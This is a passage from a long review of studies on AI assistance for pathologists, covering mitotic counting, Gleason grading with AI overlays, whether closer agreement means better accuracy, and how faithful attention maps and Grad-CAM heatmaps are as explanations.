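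The light green squares partly addressed the problem of missed findings. They let the pathologist review candidate cells that the AI had rejected, but cells that it never picked out as candidates still had no mark.

For the reference standard, the team removed the H&E stain from the slides and stained the same sections for a protein that marks dividing cells. This worked for 40 of the 50 tumours. A strength of the study is that this method made the standard largely independent of the readers, although one researcher still had to judge the stained cells.

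| What the pathologists had | Agreement between pathologists (ICC) | Count on the correct side of the cutoff | Mitotic figures found | Marked cells that were mitotic figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.70 | 75.8% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Box only | 0.81 | 86.6% | 62% | 80% |
| Box, marked cells and confidence values | 0.92 | 91.7% | 76% | 83% |
| AI alone, no pathologist | – | 95% | 81% | 84% |

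The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures how closely different pathologists' counts agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Vets use a cutoff count of five to judge a dog's prognosis.

The marks mainly helped pathologists find cells they had overlooked. Missed mitotic figures fell by 38%, but false ones fell by only 4%, and 14 of the 23 pathologists marked more false ones than before. The AI alone did better than the average pathologist using it, but in the 2018 lymph-node study, all six pathologists did better with AI than the AI did alone. One likely reason is that pathologists can easily tell immune cells from a metastasis, so they remove the tool's false marks. They judge doubtful mitotic figures much less reliably, and may also reject correct marks.

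The results were less encouraging for the four tumours with a true count below five. Pathologists put these on the correct side of the cutoff 75% of the time without AI and 50% of the time with either kind of help, the same as the AI alone. Four tumours are too few to show that AI makes pathologists less accurate on such cases. The other tumours all had counts of five or more, so the study was much better at detecting undercounting than overcounting.

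The choice of tumours also favoured the AI. The team excluded 7 of the 70 cases it first analysed because the AI's box fell outside the tumour, for example on hair follicles. In practice, a pathologist would need to notice such an error and move the box.

Higher counts also create a problem for treatment. The average count rose from 33 without AI to 52 with the box and 60 with the marks. Researchers set the cutoff of five using counts made without AI, so a more complete count could move a dog into the worse group even though its tumour is no more dangerous. Bertram and colleagues say that AI-assisted counts need new cutoffs.

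In *Evaluation of the mitotic score of invasive breast carcinomas on digital slide* (2023), two pathologists gave mitotic scores to 50 breast cancers with and without AI marks, at least four weeks apart. With the marks, agreement between them rose from a linearly weighted kappa of 0.482 to 0.672. Their scores also came closer to the consensus of three experts, which matters because two pathologists who followed the same mistaken marks would agree more without being more accurate. *Applicability of mitotic figure counting by deep learning* (2026) compared fully automatic counts with patient outcomes across 14,571 samples. Higher counts went with worse outcomes in every cancer type studied except colorectal cancer. No pathologists took part, so the study supports the value of the AI's count but not of a pathologist's count made with its help.

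### What the gains can be credited to

The dog-tumour study has the clearest evidence on this point. The box alone, which only showed pathologists which area to count, improved agreement and accuracy. Practice may have contributed because everyone went through the stages in the same order, but the software also chose better areas. The team was able to use the special stain to compare the two areas in 151 cases where a pathologist had counted more mitotic figures in her own area. In 146 of those cases, the stain showed more in the AI's area.

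The third stage introduced the marks and the confidence values together, so the study can't separate their effects. Bertram and colleagues compare their results with those of Pantanowitz and colleagues, whose readers had marks without confidence values. The share of marked cells that were really mitotic figures rose by 8.8 percentage points in the Pantanowitz study and by 2.3 in the Bertram study. This comparison gives no sign that confidence values help pathologists reject false marks, but it isn't evidence that they do harm, because the studies used different tools and reference standards. Of the 21 pathologists who answered a survey afterwards, 20 said the values had influenced some of their decisions, and many felt the values had biased them on difficult cells.

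For lymph nodes, the marks probably helped by leading pathologists to small deposits and reducing the time they spent searching elsewhere. How the marks are displayed also seems to matter. In a pilot for the 2018 study, a heatmap of tumour likelihood in a window beside the slide didn't save time the way the outlines did. Both displays showed where the tool suspected tumour, but with the outlines pathologists didn't have to match two images by eye.

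None of these studies compared marks alone with marks that came with a reason, so their gains are not evidence that explanations help. A reason might help a pathologist decide whether a marked cell is dividing, which is where her own check is weakest. It is much less likely to help her find a metastasis the tool missed, because there would be no mark to explain.

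## AI-suggested Gleason grades

When an AI tool marks immune cells in a lymph node as tumour, a pathologist can zoom in and see the mistake. Zooming in helps less with a suggested Gleason grade. If the tool marks some prostate glands as pattern 4, she may have no doubt that they are cancer, but she still has to decide whether they are poorly formed or only look that way because they were cut at an angle. Immunohistochemistry doesn't settle this, because cancerous glands lose their basal cells in both pattern 3 and pattern 4. *The evolution of prostate cancer grading*, a review, calls the distinction between the two patterns clinically pivotal but difficult, especially when glands are poorly formed.

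### A biopsy between 3 + 4 and 4 + 3

Suppose that 44% of the tumour in a core is clearly pattern 3 and 42% is clearly pattern 4. The other 14% consists of small glands that could be either. If the pathologist reads all of them as pattern 3, that pattern covers 58% of the tumour and the score is 3 + 4 = 7, grade group 2. If she reads them all as pattern 4, that pattern covers 56% and the score is 4 + 3 = 7, grade group 3. The grade group changes from 2 to 3 once she assigns more than 8 of the 14 percentage points to pattern 4.

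Suppose an AI tool puts 9 of the 14 points in pattern 4. The screen shows 49% pattern 3, 51% pattern 4 and grade group 3. If the tool had put 7 points there, the screen would show 51% pattern 3, 49% pattern 4 and grade group 2. The two overlays would differ by a few glands, but that can affect treatment. Browning and colleagues describe a man whose report changed from grade group 3 to grade group 2 after an AI check and a second opinion, which made active surveillance an option for him.

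As Egevad and colleagues point out, grading requires pathologists both to classify patterns and to estimate how much of each there is. A program can add up the area of hundreds of glands more easily than a pathologist can by eye, so the tool's percentages could correct a poor estimate. But they depend on the tool having classified the glands correctly, and the pathologist can only check that by making the same difficult judgement herself. The display can also hide this difficulty, as in Bulten and colleagues' system, which assigned each gland to a single pattern and so showed a doubtful gland in the same colour as an obvious example of that pattern.

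### The first test, with 14 readers

Bulten and colleagues' 2020 study was, to their knowledge, the first to test AI help with grading tumours. Its 14 readers, 11 certified pathologists and 3 in training, came from 12 laboratories in eight countries. They saw each biopsy next to a copy with the AI's overlay, along with the AI's percentages, Gleason score and grade group. They had no training with the system and could use it however they liked. The study compared their grades on the 100 biopsies, out of 160, that they graded both with and without AI.

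| What the researchers compared (median kappa) | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers with the three-expert standard, 100 biopsies | 0.799 | 0.872 | 0.854 |
| Readers with each other, same 100 biopsies | 0.737 | 0.859 | – |
| Readers with an international panel, 87 biopsies from another laboratory | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.748 |
| The same 87 biopsies, with linear weights | 0.576 | 0.631 | 0.584 |

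The other rows use quadratic weights, and the AI's own figures on the 87 biopsies are averages.

On the 100 biopsies, readers with less than 15 years' experience gained the most. Without AI assistance, ten of the 14 readers scored below the AI, and nine of these ten improved with it. None of the four who scored above the AI improved. Five readers scored lower with assistance, but none by more than 0.013.

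Readers would show this pattern if they simply moved towards the AI's grades, which helps anyone who is worse than the AI. But copying the AI completely would have given every reader its score of 0.854. Nine readers scored at least that well with AI, compared with four without it, so at least five rose from below the AI's score to match or exceed it. They probably kept some of their own correct grades where the AI was wrong, although practice may also have helped.

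The median reader with AI beat the AI alone by only 0.018. Bulten and colleagues' significance test compared readings with and without AI, not assisted readers with the AI alone, and on 100 biopsies such a small margin could be chance. The 87 biopsies from another laboratory provide better evidence that readers and AI together can beat either alone. The AI did worse on these than on biopsies from the hospital that supplied its training data, and it was hardly better than the unassisted readers. But 11 of the 12 participating readers improved with its help, and ten outscored it, which suggests that the readers and the AI made different mistakes. Practice could have contributed here too, because the readings were only two weeks apart.

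A second pathologist's opinion might have helped as much, but the study didn't include that comparison.

Bulten and colleagues included all the biopsies they selected, whether or not the AI graded them correctly, but they didn't report separately what readers did when it was wrong. The small losses among the best readers are somewhat reassuring, but a reader who replaced five correct grades with the AI's wrong ones and corrected five similar mistakes elsewhere would have much the same kappa.

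Only two readers expected to have done better because of the AI, but nine scored higher with it. Most thought the AI made them faster, though nobody timed them. They found the coloured overlay the most useful part of the display and the suggested grade group the least useful. This makes sense, because an overlay lets a pathologist disagree about one gland at a time.

### Twenty general pathologists

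Nagpal, Foote and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the Use of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Pathologist Assessment*, tested Google's grading assistant with 20 general pathologists. Each pathologist read 240 biopsies from 240 patients twice, once with AI and once without, with at least four weeks between readings of the same biopsy. The team randomly divided the pathologists into two groups that switched between reading with and without AI after every ten biopsies. Because of this crossover design, practice couldn't favour AI as it could in Bulten and colleagues' study.

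The reference standard was the majority opinion of specialists in urological pathology. The pathologists agreed with it on 69.7% of biopsies without AI and 75.3% with AI, a difference of 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 7.9). For grade group 1 biopsies, agreement rose from 72.3% to 78.5%. In secondary analyses, the pathologists also detected tumours better, agreed more closely with one another, read biopsies faster and were more confident when they used AI.

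The average pathologist agreed with the specialists on about 13 more of the 240 biopsies, but still disagreed with them on about 59. This gain is a net figure, so she could have corrected 13 grades and made no new mistakes, or corrected 25 and made 12 new ones.

Some new mistakes probably occurred. In an interview, *AI Improves Accuracy of Prostate Cancer Grading* (2020), Dave Steiner, a team member who also led the 2018 lymph-node study, said that pathologists could often ignore the AI's errors, but not always. He called for research on how such errors interact with a pathologist's own uncertainty. Measuring this interaction requires a record of each pathologist's first judgement on the cases that the AI got wrong.

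The assistant suggested a grade and drew an overlay on the slide. The 20 pathologists who used it also appear to be the ones for whom Cai and colleagues wrote their introductory slides, which told them when to lean towards the AI's grade group 1. If so, the gain is due to the tool and the instructions together. Bulten and colleagues thought such preparation might have increased the benefit in their own study.

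Steiner found a time saving of about 13% per biopsy, compared with nearly 50% for slides with micrometastases in his earlier study, perhaps because a pathologist who has found the cancer still has to grade it. The rise in confidence is harder to interpret. It would be useful if the pathologists had become more confident only where they were right, but we can't tell from an average whether they did.

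### Specialists in daily practice

Both studies above used old biopsies. *Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading and Prostate Cancer Detection* (2026) reports a test on 130 consecutive cases at two Dutch hospitals between January and June 2025. The cases gave 283 biopsy entries, of which 182 contained tumour. Three uropathologists divided the entries among themselves. They read each entry without AI, then the Paige Prostate Suite assessed it, and the same pathologist read it again with the AI's help.

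With AI, the pathologists changed the grade group of 30 of the 182 tumour entries (16.5%), 24 by one grade group and six by two. Eleven of the changes were between grade groups 1 and 2, which can affect treatment. In 279 of the 283 entries, the readings with and without AI agreed on whether there was tumour, and the four differences all involved grade group 1. The pathologists also became more confident in their grading.

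The reference standard was the pathologist's own reading without AI, so the study could measure how often pathologists changed their grades, but not whether the changes were correct. Correcting a mistake after seeing the AI's output would count as a departure from the standard, just as making a new mistake would. The team concludes that AI may be a powerful tool for more accurate patient management, but the results don't show that pathologists graded more accurately with AI than without it.

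The AI also may not have caused all 30 changes. Pathologists sometimes give a different grade when they look at the same biopsy twice, and the team didn't include a second reading without AI for comparison. The pathologists were specialists, and in Bulten and colleagues' study the most experienced readers gained little from AI, so changing one tumour entry in six is a large effect if AI caused most of the changes. It would be useful to know how an independent panel would grade those 30 entries.

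Browning and colleagues' English study suggests that pathologists don't simply adopt the AI's grade when they change their minds. In the phase where pathologists reported first and then saw the AI's output, the grade group changed in 19 of 386 cases. The final grade matched the AI's suggestion in only 9 of the 19. Most disagreements with the AI went to a second opinion, which often led to no change or to a grade different from both the pathologist's and the AI's. The rate of change was lower than in the Dutch study, but Browning and colleagues counted patients rather than biopsy entries, and their rules didn't require a review when the pathologist and the AI differed only over whether a case was grade group 4 or 5.

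In routine work, pathologists who feel sure are less likely to ask for help. Eloy, Asaturova and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical advantages in providing artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, describe an earlier experiment in which four experienced pathologists asked for nearly 40% fewer second opinions when they used Paige Prostate. Their accuracy was already very high and didn't improve. This is a good result if the second opinions were unnecessary, but it would be worrying if pathologists stopped asking about biopsies that are also difficult for the AI.

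*Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (2026) describes a system that highlights Gleason patterns and suggests a grade group. Eleven pathologists read the 150 test slides without the tool, so the study compares the AI with pathologists but does not test whether it helps them.

### Does closer agreement mean better grading?

Pathologists who use AI agree with each other more. This doesn't necessarily mean they grade better, because agreement also rises if everyone moves to the same suggestion, whether or not it is right.

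Suppose ten pathologists grade the borderline core without AI. Six choose grade group 2 and four choose grade group 3, so 21 of the 45 possible pairs agree (47%). If an AI tool suggests grade group 2 and three of the four switch, nine choose grade group 2 and 36 pairs agree (80%). If it suggests grade group 3 instead and five of the six switch, nine choose grade group 3 and 80% of pairs again agree. If the right answer is grade group 2, the share of pathologists who are right rises from 60% to 90% in the first case and falls to 10% in the second.

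Nagpal et al. and Bulten et al. avoided the simplest form of this mistake by also comparing readers with specialists who weren't using the AI. Agreement with those specialists rose in both studies, so the readers can't only have been converging on bad suggestions, though convergence could still account for part of the change.

Bulten and colleagues' figures allow a rough check of whether readers' mistakes were related, since kappa with quadratic weights behaves much like a correlation. If the mistakes were unrelated, two readers who each match the standard at 0.799 should match each other at about 0.799 × 0.799 = 0.64. Their actual agreement without AI was 0.737, probably in part because many readers misgrade the same biopsies. With AI, the expected figure is 0.872 × 0.872 = 0.76 and the actual one was 0.859. Actual agreement exceeds expected agreement by about 0.10 in both cases. Because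 readers made fewer mistakes with AI, that excess is a larger share of the gap between expected and perfect agreement, at roughly two-fifths of 0.24 compared with roughly a quarter of 0.36 without AI.

By this estimate, the readers became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes were more alike. This could happen if readers followed the same wrong suggestions, or if the AI didn't help on a group of difficult biopsies. The calculation uses median values from only 14 readers, so it's at most a hint that some of the extra agreement was on wrong grades.

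Agreement between pathologists is still useful in itself. Bulten and colleagues argue that reducing the variation between pathologists could make the grade a better guide to prognosis and make treatment depend less on who reads the biopsy. If all pathologists graded slightly too high in the same way, urologists could in principle allow for it, but they can't do that for differences they don't know about. This works only if everyone has the same bias, and Eloy and colleagues note that different AI tools don't fully agree on the same task. Two hospitals with different tools could each have excellent internal agreement and still grade the same biopsy differently.

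Comparing readers with experts has limits too, because disagreements among the experts affect the score. *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection* (2023) compared an AI tool's grades with those of pathologists on two sets of biopsies. The tool's kappa was 0.77 on one set and 0.72 on the other, within the range of the individual pathologists. On the biopsies where the pathologists reached a consensus, the tool scored 0.903 and 0.855. The tool therefore did very well on biopsies with an agreed grade, but pathologists are most likely to want help with the others, such as borderline cores.

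Grading rules also affect how closely AI grades match pathologists' grades. *Critical evaluation of artificial intelligence as a digital twin of pathologists* (2024) compared a program called vPatho with six pathologists. On slides from surgically removed prostates, their agreement on grades was only 0.44. It rose to 0.64 when the researchers raised the threshold for counting a secondary pattern from 5% to 10%. The new rule brought the program's grades closer to the pathologists' without making it any better at recognising glands.

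### Checking grades against what happens to patients

A grade is meant to predict how a cancer will behave, so the best test of AI-assisted grades is whether they predict this better than unassisted ones. Steiner described whether they do as an open question in 2020. Most of the evidence since then concerns the AI's own grades, not those of pathologists using it.

Eloy and colleagues' pilot study at one institution compared patients' Gleason scores from biopsy with their scores after prostate removal, when pathologists can examine the whole tumour. Pathologists read the biopsies without AI for the first 25 patients, up to April 2023, and with Paige Prostate for the next 30. The two scores matched for 15 of the 25 patients (60%) in the first group and 22 of the 30 (73.3%) in the second. A difference of this size between such small groups could easily be due to chance.

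The largest improvement was in grade group 1. Of the patients with that grade on biopsy, one of nine (11%) still had it after surgery when the biopsy was graded without AI, compared with three of eight (38%) when it was graded with AI. Eloy and colleagues consider this important for choosing patients for active surveillance, but the numbers are small. AI didn't improve the match for higher grades. It also didn't bring estimates of the percentage of pattern 4 on biopsy closer to those after surgery, with a correlation of 0.693 with AI and 0.821 without. There is therefore no sign in this small study that AI helps pathologists tell pattern 3 from pattern 4.

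A biopsy grade can differ from the grade after surgery because the needle missed the worst part of the tumour, even if the pathologist graded the sample correctly. Better sampling in the later group could therefore have produced the same improvement without AI. The grade after surgery also depends on a pathologist's judgement, so using it as the reference reduces the sampling problem but doesn't remove disagreement over patterns. Eloy and colleagues warn that AI may bias pathologists into agreeing with it when they shouldn't.

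*Comparison of Pathologist and Artificial Intelligence-based Grading for Prediction of Metastatic Outcomes* (Oliveira, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared how well AI grades and pathologists' grades predicted metastasis in 777 patients who had had their prostates removed. Metastasis is an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of gland patterns. The study measured prediction with the C-index, which is roughly the probability that, of two patients, the one with the higher grade develops metastases sooner, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both sets of grades scored 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.81).

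That is good evidence that an AI's grades can be about as informative as a pathologist's, at least on slides from surgery. *AI Model for Prostate Biopsies Predicts Cancer Survival* (2022) reports a similar result for biopsy grades and recurrence after surgery. In several studies covered by a systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Conventional Methods for NCCN Risk Stratification* (2026), AI grading or related classifiers predicted long-term outcomes at least as well as pathologists or standard risk tools. If the AI and the pathologist are equally good and make different mistakes, combining their grades could improve prediction. But these results don't show whether pathologists combine them well, since nobody in the comparisons read slides with the AI's help.

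Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Active Surveillance and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a study of men under active surveillance whose cancer a pathologist had put in grade group 1. Men whose original biopsies the AI graded higher were more likely than the others to have grade group 2 or higher at a later biopsy. This held in two separate groups of patients, which suggests that the AI's disagreement with the pathologist was informative.

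Tamara Lotan, a pathologist on the study, concludes that the AI was better than the human eye at predicting who might later need treatment. But the comparison favored the AI, because every man had entered surveillance with the same grade from a pathologist, so those grades couldn't distinguish between them. A second pathologist reviewing the same biopsies might have picked out many of the same men as the AI.

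## Heatmaps and written criteria as explanations of an AI result

When an AI tool gives a biopsy a higher grade group than the pathologist did, its overlay shows which glands it classified as pattern 4, but not why it chose pattern 4 over pattern 3. Developers have tried to explain such results with heatmaps and with written explanations that name features pathologists use themselves, such as fused glands.

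### Attention maps

The slide-level model described earlier turns each patch into a list of numbers, *h*, gives it a weight, *a*, and adds the weighted lists into one description of the slide, *z*. An attention map colours each patch by its weight. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) proposed this way of combining patches. The usual alternatives were to average the patches' lists or to take the largest value at each position in them, and neither can adapt to the task. With a plain average, pattern 5 covering 2% of the tissue would supply only 2% of the slide's description.

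Ilse and colleagues let a small network choose the weights. It first gives each patch a raw score:

*s*ₖ = *w* · tanh(*V* *h*ₖ)

*V* is a grid of learned numbers that mixes the entries of *h*ₖ into a new list. The tanh function squeezes each entry of that list to between −1 and 1, and *w* is a list of learned numbers that weights the entries and adds them up. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into weights:

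*a*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) ÷ [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)]

The weights are all positive and sum to 1. A patch whose raw score is one point higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight.

Training adjusts *V* and *w* to make the slide's diagnosis more accurate, with no target for the weights themselves. Ilse and colleagues write that high weights should "ideally" go to the patches that make a slide positive, and they call the weights a proxy for patch-by-patch scores. A benign slide has no such patches, but its weights still have to sum to 1, so some patches always get the highest weights.

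The usual way of colouring the map makes this worse. Suppose a benign slide and a slide with cancer have five patches each, though real slides have thousands.

| Patch | Benign slide: raw score | Weight | Colour value | Cancer slide: raw score | Weight | Colour value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.172 | 0 | 0 | 0.041 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.172 | 0 | 0 | 0.041 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.01 |
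| D | 0.2 | 0.210 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.01 |
| E | 0.4 | 0.256 | 1 | 3 | 0.823 | 1 |

The software colours each patch by (weight − smallest weight) ÷ (largest weight − smallest weight), which stretches each slide's weights to fill a scale from 0 (blue) to 1 (red). Patch E has 82% of the weight on the cancer slide and 26% on the benign slide, where an even split would give it 20%. It is the same red on both, so the pathologist sees a bright spot on the benign slide even though the model detected nothing remarkable there.

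Rescaling makes the differences between patches visible. With 5,000 patches the average weight is 0.0002, so on a fixed scale from 0 to 1 nearly every patch would look blue. Raw weights wouldn't make slides comparable either, because a patch's weight falls as the slide gets more tissue. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) rescales weights within each slide in this way and calls its processing intentionally conservative, since it adds no smoothing. That description is fair, but the colours only rank patches within a slide.

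### Why a bright patch need not be tumour

A patch's attention weight determines how much it counts, and the final layer determines whether it counts for or against cancer. Suppose the final layer gives patch A a score of −1 (against cancer), patch B +3 (for cancer) and patch C 0, and their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The total is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4, which corresponds to a cancer probability of 60% on the standard logistic scale. Patch A is the brightest on the attention map, but it is the only patch that counts against cancer. It might show a large, clearly benign gland.

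This example is simpler than most real models because its final layer only does addition. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) notes that real networks include non-linear steps, so patches with low attention can still contribute substantially to the prediction. The model may therefore have used areas that appear dark on the map.

The weights are at least part of the model's own calculation, and Innani and colleagues contrast them with methods that researchers apply to a model after training. An attention map shows the weights accurately. It misleads only when someone reads it as a map of tumour or of the reasons for the result. The usual captions encourage this misreading. For example, *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026) shows a lung cancer slide coloured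 from blue to red and presents attention scores as helping to identify the patches "most relevant to the diagnosis".

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works on an image classifier, such as a network that assigns a Gleason pattern to one patch. The later layers of the network hold feature maps, which are coarse grids of numbers showing how strongly the network detected some visual feature at each position. The method has three steps:

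1. Choose a class, such as pattern 4, and calculate its gradient at every position of every feature map, which is how much the pattern 4 score would rise if the number there rose slightly.
2. Average the gradients over each feature map, which gives that map a single weight.
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together and replace any negative total with zero.

In symbols, the heatmap is max(0, *α*₁*A*₁ + *α*₂*A*₂ + …), where *A* is a feature map and *α* its average gradient.

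Suppose two feature maps have four squares each, one responding to fused glands and the other to separate, round glands. The gradients of the pattern 4 score on the first map are 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, so its weight is their average, 0.5. The second map's weight is −0.4, because separate glands make pattern 4 less likely.

| Square | Fused-gland map | Separate-gland map | Weighted total | Heatmap |
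|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the patch, which is why Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs. Only the top left square is highlighted. The top right square, which counted strongly against pattern 4, looks the same as the empty square at the bottom right. To see why the tool didn't label the patch as pattern 3, a pathologist would also need the heatmap for pattern 3.

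Grad-CAM can draw a map for any class, including one to which the model assigns a very low probability. If the software rescales the maps, the map for an unlikely class may be as bright as the map for a likely one. On the borderline core from the previous section, the maps for pattern 3 and pattern 4 might highlight the same small glands. That would confirm that these glands matter to the grade, which the pathologist already knows.

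### Testing whether a heatmap is faithful

Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Neither heatmaps nor written criteria guarantee it. The most direct test is occlusion, in which researchers change the highlighted area and check whether the model's output changes.

In the core that an AI tool put in grade group 4 with 62% confidence, the heatmap highlights the speck of possible pattern 5. Researchers can test whether the speck affected the result by covering it and running the tool again. If the confidence falls to 20%, the speck mattered. If it falls only to 60%, the speck made little difference, even though the heatmap highlighted it. The researchers also need to cover an area of the same size elsewhere, in case covering any part of the image lowers the confidence.

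Occlusion shows that the attention map of the invented three-patch slide is misleading about the main evidence for cancer. Removing patch A, the brightest one, makes the other two weights grow to 0.6 and 0.4 so that they still sum to 1, and the cancer probability rises from 60% to 86%. Removing only patch B lowers the probability from 60% to 33%, so patch B was the main evidence for cancer, although patch A was brighter.

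The result of a faithfulness test depends on how the researchers change the image. If they cover an area with a black square, the model may react to the square because it doesn't look like tissue. Innani and colleagues recommend more realistic changes, such as blurring the area or filling it in with neighbouring tissue. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which tested seven kinds of heatmap on breast MRI scans, reports that the ranking of the methods can depend on the kind of change used. There is no reason to expect tissue slides to avoid this problem, so a claim that one heatmap method is more faithful than another needs a description of the test.

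Redundant evidence can also make a heatmap misleadingly fail a removal test. If a slide has 200 patches of obvious tumour, removing the ten brightest may change nothing, even though the model used them, because the other 190 contain the same evidence. Researchers can also test whether the highlighted patches would be enough by themselves. *GCE-MIL* (2026) calls these two tests necessity and sufficiency, and adds a third, recoverability. It reports that existing attention-based methods fail all three, though its comparison isn't neutral because it also proposes a replacement. *ReaMIL* (2026) similarly warns that patches with high attention can be redundant or partly spurious, and that techniques for making heatmaps look more convincing usually don't measure how much evidence a decision needs.

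*Explainable AI for Computational Pathology Identifies Model Limitations and Tissue Biomarkers* describes experiments that altered patches of tissue in slides and measured how the predictions changed. In models that detect breast cancer metastases, attention maps often highlighted regions that didn't directly influence the prediction. The experiments also showed that the models could miss small tumours and be misled by non-tumour tissue. A pathologist would want to know about both problems, but an attention map alone wouldn't reveal either.

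*xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and Eberle, 2024) offers an alternative that traces the prediction backwards through the step that combines the patches. Innani and colleagues write that the most exact methods, including this kind of tracing, often take hours per slide, so most researchers use Grad-CAM or attention, which are faster. They recommend reporting at least one gradient-based and one occlusion-type method together and treating disagreement between them as a warning.

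A faithful heatmap can still show a bad reason. If a model classifies slides as cancerous because of pen marks, the heatmap highlights the pen marks, which is very useful to a developer. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2019) describes a network that had learned to rely on the centre of each patch because of a bias in its training data. A heatmap of a single example exposed the problem.

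The opposite case is more dangerous for a pathologist. A heatmap can highlight exactly the glands she would have looked at, while the model relied on something else. Innani and colleagues therefore separate causal validity (whether the highlighted feature influences the prediction) from causability (whether the explanation helps an expert understand the result in clinical terms). A pathologist looking at a heatmap can judge only causability. To judge causal validity, she would need to change the image and rerun the model. This is in effect the "what-if" question that Plass and colleagues want viewers to support.

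Researchers usually check heatmaps by eye too. The pathologists who reviewed the maps in *Spatial Blindness* found them consistent with tumour-relevant regions, which is an encouraging sign for the model but doesn't establish that those regions drove its output.

### Five heatmaps in Augsburg

Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025) asked pathologists what they thought of heatmaps in *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*. All 15 pathologists in the department at the University Hospital of Augsburg took part. Nine were between 26 and 35 years old, most graded prostate cancer at least monthly, and about half had no experience with AI in pathology.

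The team trained its own network on prostate biopsies from the hospital to sort tiles 256 micrometres wide into benign tissue, the three Gleason patterns and other categories. For the study, the team picked ten slides from ten patients on which the AI's grading was "generally accurate". The pathologists attended sessions of 60 to 90 minutes in groups of one to five. After a short introduction, they evaluated as many slides as they could, between one and five each, for a total of 44 evaluations.

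The screen had four linked views of the slide, with the AI's Gleason pattern in one and the explanations in others. Each explanation came in two versions. The general overlay averaged over all classes to show which areas influenced the model's output. The class-based overlay showed which areas supported one pattern, leaving out tiles where the model gave that pattern a probability below 0.3. A bar chart showed the AI's certainty in each classification.

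| Method | How it works | What it highlights | Most common place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | A variant of Grad-CAM that copes better with several objects of one kind | Broad areas | First, in 29 of 44 |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps weighted by their average gradients | Broad areas | Second, in 23 of 44 |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up each pixel's gradients between a black image and the real one | Scattered pixels | Third, in 16 of 44 |
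| Guided backpropagation | Traces the result back through the network with guidance from higher layers | Edges and small shapes | Fourth, in 13 of 44 |
| Saliency maps | Takes the strongest gradient for each pixel across the colour channels | Fine detail | Fifth, in 20 of 44 |

Pathologists also rated each method from 1 to 5. Grad-CAM++ averaged 3.95 for how well the marked areas matched the regions of interest, compared with 3.30 for saliency maps. It scored 3.52 for precision, while the three pixel-level methods scored between 2.86 and 2.91. Pathologists also rated it more transparent and understandable than saliency maps and guided backpropagation.

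The team's significance tests assume independent answers, but 15 people gave all 44 sets, so the evidence for these differences is weaker than the p-values suggest. The preference for broad areas over scattered pixels is consistent enough that it is probably real. It makes sense for Gleason grading, where the pathologist judges whole glands.

Of the 44 answers about explanations in general, 29 agreed that explanations were helpful, 27 that they improved trustworthiness and 36 that they made the AI easier to comprehend. Manz and colleagues conclude that explanations can improve the usefulness and acceptance of AI. However, everyone saw explanations on every slide, so the study didn't compare pathologists' acceptance with and without them, and the answers reflect the pathologists' own impressions of the effect. Some people answered five times and others once, so the 27 answers can't be converted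 into a share of pathologists.

The study collected questionnaire ratings from the pathologists but didn't score their grades against a reference standard, so it can't show whether any added trust came with better grading. The team also chose slides that the AI had graded well, which gave the pathologists little chance to see explanations of wrong grades. The team says further research should examine whether explanations help pathologists detect misclassifications, particularly in difficult cases.

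During the sessions, the pathologists found it hard to distinguish the AI's classification from the explanation of it. The general overlay ran from blue to red, with red marking the areas that most influenced the model's classification, but the participants were used to red meaning malignant. The Gleason overlay on the same screen also used red, for pattern 5. A pathologist could easily have read a red patch in the general overlay as the most aggressive cancer, when the color meant only that the patch had strongly influenced the classification, perhaps toward benign.

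The class-based overlay used the Gleason colours, and pathologists preferred it to the general one for four of the five methods. With Grad-CAM, 33 of 44 answers favoured it. Manz and colleagues consider it easier to interpret for this reason. It probably is, but using the same colours for an explanation and a result could make them even harder to tell apart.

The team also noticed during the evaluation that the general Grad-CAM overlay was inverted, so it highlighted regions it should have left dark. Grad-CAM still came second, which Manz and colleagues take as a sign that pathologists clearly prefer methods that highlight wider regions. Some pathologists may instead have rated the map on its appearance and not seen that it was wrong, but the evidence doesn't settle this. Most pathologists preferred the class-based version, and the team reports no fault in it, so the ranking may reflect their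 opinion of that version. Grad-CAM also drew eight negative comments, compared with four for Grad-CAM++, and some may have been reactions to the inverted map. But the questionnaire couldn't distinguish a faithful map from a plausible one, because a pathologist can only compare the marked areas with the areas she considers important.

### Gleason criteria as the explanation

A heatmap over a group of glands leaves the pathologist to guess which feature affected the AI's result, such as the glands' shape, their spacing or the colour of the stain. Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and Mehrtens (2025), in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, argue that this vagueness invites confirmation bias, because people tend to see their own reasons in the highlighted area. Their model, GleasonXAI, names the features instead.

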